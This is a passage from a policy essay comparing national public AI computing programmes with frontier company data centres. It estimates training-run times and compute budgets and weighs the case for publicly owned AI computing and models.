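| Saudi Arabia's Humain | no single public figure | commercial data centres and company shares | 500-megawatt site for xAI announced, November 2025 |

Canada's C$2 billion strategy is the closest to a research programme, since up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers. Only that half should count as research computing. Another C$700 million is for data centres that companies and universities propose, and C$300 million helps smaller firms pay for computing time. The government also promised Cohere, a Toronto AI company, up to C$240 million towards capacity in a commercial data centre.

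India's programme mostly subsidises chips that the government doesn't own. Start-ups, researchers and students apply for time on machines that private providers run, and the government pays part of the hourly price. This gets computing to users quickly, because the providers may already have the hardware, but the access lasts only as long as the subsidy. The 38,000 chips are of many kinds, from several manufacturers, so they are not equivalent to 38,000 H100s.

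South Korea bought about 10,000 Nvidia B200s and 3,000 H200s and placed them with domestic cloud companies for universities, research institutes and firms to use. Together, these chips amount to roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than JUPITER. The much larger number often seen in the news comes from October 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country. Up to 50,000 of those were for the government's programme, and most of the others were for Samsung, Hyundai and other large companies.

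Britain's £500 million fund could buy about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Isambard-AI's price, but it invests mainly in companies. Those companies may spend the money on computing, but the chips they buy won't be part of the national resource, and university researchers can't apply to use them.

In the Gulf, state money can pay for very large sites that add nothing to public research computing. Humain, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, agreed in November 2025 to develop a data centre of at least 500 megawatts for xAI. If all 500 megawatts went to IT equipment and the site had as many chips per megawatt as Abilene, it would have about 620,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum number of chips for all seven EU gigafactories combined. The chips will take time to arrive, as the US government that month approved exports to Humain equivalent to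 only up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or some 90,000 H100-equivalents.

Saudi Arabia would gain rent, jobs and perhaps some influence over its tenant. But the tenant decides which models run there, and Saudi researchers have no special right to use the chips. The site therefore counts as frontier company capacity, regardless of who paid for the building. If Humain reserved part of it for Saudi universities and let their researchers apply to use it, that part would count as public.

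## What does the gap prevent, and would a public option close it?

### A frontier-sized training run

If one team had Isambard-AI to itself and ran its 5,448 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, it could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 18 months. A machine roughly the size of JUPITER, with 25,000 of these chips, would need about four months for the same run.

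| Machine | FLOP in 90 days | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (5,448 chips) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 18 months |
| Horizon (10,000 H100-equivalents) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 months |
| A machine of 25,000 chips | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 days |

These times matter because 10²⁶ FLOP is close to what some frontier models need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the essay disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,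 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some models had used considerably less.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure appears to include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. That stage uses chips inefficiently. If half of a 10²⁶ run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, Isambard-AI would need more than three and a half years to complete it.

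Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take the whole of Isambard-AI about 1.5 years, and no project will get the whole machine for that long. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that it runs at more than 90% of capacity. A committee of UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding body, gives about three-quarters of the time to academic research and the rest to companies. For some projects, applicants have asked for ten times as much time as was available. A project with a tenth of the machine would need 15 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

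### The computing behind the final run

A company also does far more computing than the final training run for a released model requires. It tests ideas at small scale, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public.

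A final training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours. If that were 9.6% of the computing used to develop the model, the total would be about 730 million hours, or 15 years of Isambard-AI at its theoretical maximum. At MiniMax's share, it would take six and a half years. This is a rough calculation, since a company's experiments in one year may serve several models. Denain and Wu also warn that their percentages measure spending and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. This matters less here, because other users of a shared machine can't use a chip reserved for an experiment, even when it is idle.

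Anthropic's computing budget appears to be split in a similar way. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it spent on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. At the rental price Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a 10²⁶ run would cost between $105 million and $210 million, so Anthropic's bill for that quarter would have paid for roughly 50 to 95 such runs.

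Even with 10²⁶ FLOP, an outside team would probably end up with a weaker model than Anthropic's. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and much of that efficiency must come from experiments whose results the company keeps to itself. An outside team can skip some experiments by copying methods that work, but only if it can learn what those methods are.

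### Apertus, trained on a public machine

Switzerland has tried something close to the worked example. In September 2025 its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They trained it on Alps, a public computer with more than 10,000 GH200 chips that also serves other sciences. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard approximation gives its training computation:

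6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a sixteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Apertus technical report, the run used up to 4,096 chips at once and took about 6 million chip-hours, which implies utilisation of roughly 30%. At that utilisation, Isambard-AI would need two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 18 months above is somewhat optimistic.

Apertus performed about as well as other models whose makers publish everything, and less well than the best models that companies let people download. It's still a serious model, and no ordinary grant would have produced it. Training it took six million GPU hours, which is an eighth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, or 60 grants of 100,000 hours. The Swiss institutes could train it because they agreed to commit a large block of time on a shared machine to one project.

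### Does computing decide who does research?

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed popularised the term "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. After 2012, when deep learning took off and graphics chips became essential to it, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at AI conferences, while universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground. To test whether deep learning had caused the shift, they used conferences in other areas of computing to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without deep learning. The actual results diverged from that estimate. This is good evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that chips were the reason, because the same institutions were hiring the best-known researchers and had more data.

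Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that academic laboratories' share of large training runs fell from roughly 65% to roughly 10% in about a decade. Academics still worked on large models, but increasingly by studying and adapting ones that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that fewer people independent of those companies would understand how such models are made. Pilz and colleagues measured a similar shift in supercomputing capacity from the public sector to companies.

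There is also a gap between universities and national laboratories. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared computing at more than 50 American research institutions with government and company machines. Capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry to university capacity would grow nearly eightfold in five years. The survey leaves out temporary cloud credits, so it misses some of the computing that academics use. It also includes both scientific supercomputers and AI clusters, whose speeds are hard to compare directly.

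Researchers are less sure that computing is the problem. CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023). They were more likely to name talent than computing as what limited their choice of projects, and more likely to say they would spend extra money on people. Academics did not report using much less computing than researchers in industry.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, partly because CSET published it in April 2023, before most of the growth in frontier training. People also choose projects to suit the machines they have, so a researcher who gave up on training large models years ago may sincerely report no shortage. But small budgets go further than academics tend to assume. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) showed that four chips could reproduce a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days. Its makers had used 64 chips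 for three days.

The studies are compatible if most AI researchers need modest computing and a minority need a great deal. A simple model of research suggests how much more the minority would gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × R&D computing⁰·⁴⁵

A group with the same staff as a company team and a hundredth of its computing would then progress at about an eighth of the speed, because 100⁰·⁴⁵ is about 8. Britain's planned twentyfold expansion would make its existing researchers just under four times as fast. The exponents are guesses, fitted to companies that are trying to build better models, and they are a poor guide to projects that can't start at all below some minimum size. But they suggest that when one machine is 200 or 300 times larger than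 another, the difference in what people can discover with them is smaller than that.

### Which safety research needs a frontier model?

Much AI safety research can be done on public machines. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, requires access to the model's weights (its parameter values) but not the computing power to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI to let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computing to show how attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

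Downloadable models are recent enough to make this work relevant. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Researchers can also use them to study the later stages of training without paying for the first. According to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Much of what makes a model useful or unsafe may therefore arise in a stage that an outside team can repeat on a smaller scale with a downloaded model.

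Some questions require the companies' own systems. An outsider can test a closed model's behaviour through the ordinary paid service, but can't inspect its weights, its training data or how employees use it before release. Also, no one can be sure that a safety method that works on a small model will work on a much larger one until someone tests it there.

Even in safety research, the companies probably have more computing than the public programmes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes its 6% figure from a snapshot of one week. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of those went to R&D, safety work's 6% share would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than Isambard-AI and JUPITER combined. Anthropic's total has grown since, so the July figure was probably higher. But Anthropic chooses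 what that work investigates and how much of it to publish.

### Scrutiny, and the cheaper alternative

A public option for AI means computing or models that government provides alongside private ones. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that the US government should own and run AI infrastructure and develop its own models, so that it has in-house expertise and doesn't depend on a few companies for essential functions. Mozilla's *Public AI* (2024) focuses more on uses that markets neglect. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, in its *Public AI* white paper (2025), proposes that there always be at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones.

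One expected benefit of public computing is independent scrutiny. A government could get some of that without buying chips, by requiring companies to let outside researchers examine their models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended this kind of access alongside public computing.

How well access works depends on who sets the terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had the right to disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic plans to go further, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside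 frontier labs*, by embedding evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

No public computer would have given METR that evidence, redacted or not. For checking a closed model, spending on access, and on laws that guarantee it, seems likely to achieve more than spending on chips. But researchers can lose access for reasons outside the company's control. Olson recalls that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. British or French researchers whose work depended on those models would have had to stop. Access to a finished model also doesn't let researchers repeat its training with different data to see what changes. Public machines make such experiments possible at a smaller scale.

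### Neglected research, and money spread thin

The argument about neglected research is easier to support with examples. Oxford researchers are using Isambard-AI to train models that could help create personalised cancer vaccines, and a group at Imperial College London is building a model that might detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood test. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work that they could not have done without free access. This suggests that the machine isn't simply replacing computing that researchers would otherwise have bought. However, the respondents had already won time on the machine, and high demand for free computing doesn't show how much it is worth.

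Critics can reply that such programmes support too many projects to achieve much with any of them. If the NAIRR pilot had had all 1,800 of its H100-equivalents for two and a half years and divided the time equally among its 900 teams, each would have received about 44,000 H100-hours. That is enough for 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the Apertus run. The real average must be lower, because the machines also serve other programmes.

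The usual remedy is to concentrate allocations on a few large projects, as the Swiss did. CSET's survey suggests that this need not hurt most researchers, if they are more short of staff than of chips. But administrators would have to refuse many small projects, and they could choose the wrong large ones. NAIRR's broad access also helps train students. It supported 6,000 of them in its first two years, and few needed a hundred chips for their training. A sensible compromise would reserve a fixed share of a machine, perhaps an eighth, for one or two large runs a year.

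### Independence, and models that are good enough

In 2021 two research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, criticised the plan for NAIRR in *Democratize AI?* They argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would give public money to the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce, and would train a generation of researchers to depend on those companies' tools.

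The charge fits NAIRR's cloud donations well, and it may fit the gigafactories if American cloud companies become their main tenants. It applies less to Isambard-AI, which Britain owns outright, so no cloud company collects rent on it, although Nvidia sold the chips. Governments that prefer to rent could also use smaller companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. However, much of the remainder belongs to the big cloud companies, and Epoch AI finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than supply, which could make renting expensive.

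A drawback of owning hardware is that it ages quickly. When Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, the largest company site was about 55 times its size. By late November 2026 the ratio was about 270. Isambard-AI had not become any slower, and people can do more with the same chips as training methods improve. Aging is therefore a serious objection to a public machine meant to keep up with the frontier, but a much weaker objection to one meant for vaccine research.

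Bertelsmann's proposal does aim to keep up. If it required one 10²⁶ run a year, with experiments in the proportions that Denain and Wu found, the computing would cost about $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion a year at their rental prices. A large country or the EU could afford that, but even the low estimate is slightly more than the entire annual cost of the NAIRR Task Force's unfunded plan, which averaged $433 million.

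Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, has a more modest aim. "You can still build something that's good enough," he told Olson. A bank that wants summaries of its internal reports doesn't need a model that can solve advanced mathematics. The start-up Cosine is using Isambard-AI to train a model partly on British data. It plans to offer the model to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers, which could run it on their own servers if an American supplier cut them off.

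The two Chinese companies' spending suggests that this is realistic. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At Denain and Wu's prices, MiniMax's total would rent 47 million to 94 million chip-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in one to two years of full-time use. But these companies had help that a public project might not want to use. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

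Their success also means that public models have to compete with free ones, since a British bank can already download a good Chinese model at no cost. Olson argues that customers get a say in what a domestic model learns to do, and several British finance and defence firms are already helping Cosine decide. Public models can also be more open. Most downloadable models come with little beyond the final weights, but Apertus's makers also published the training data and intermediate versions, so a regulator or a doctoral student can investigate where a behaviour came from.
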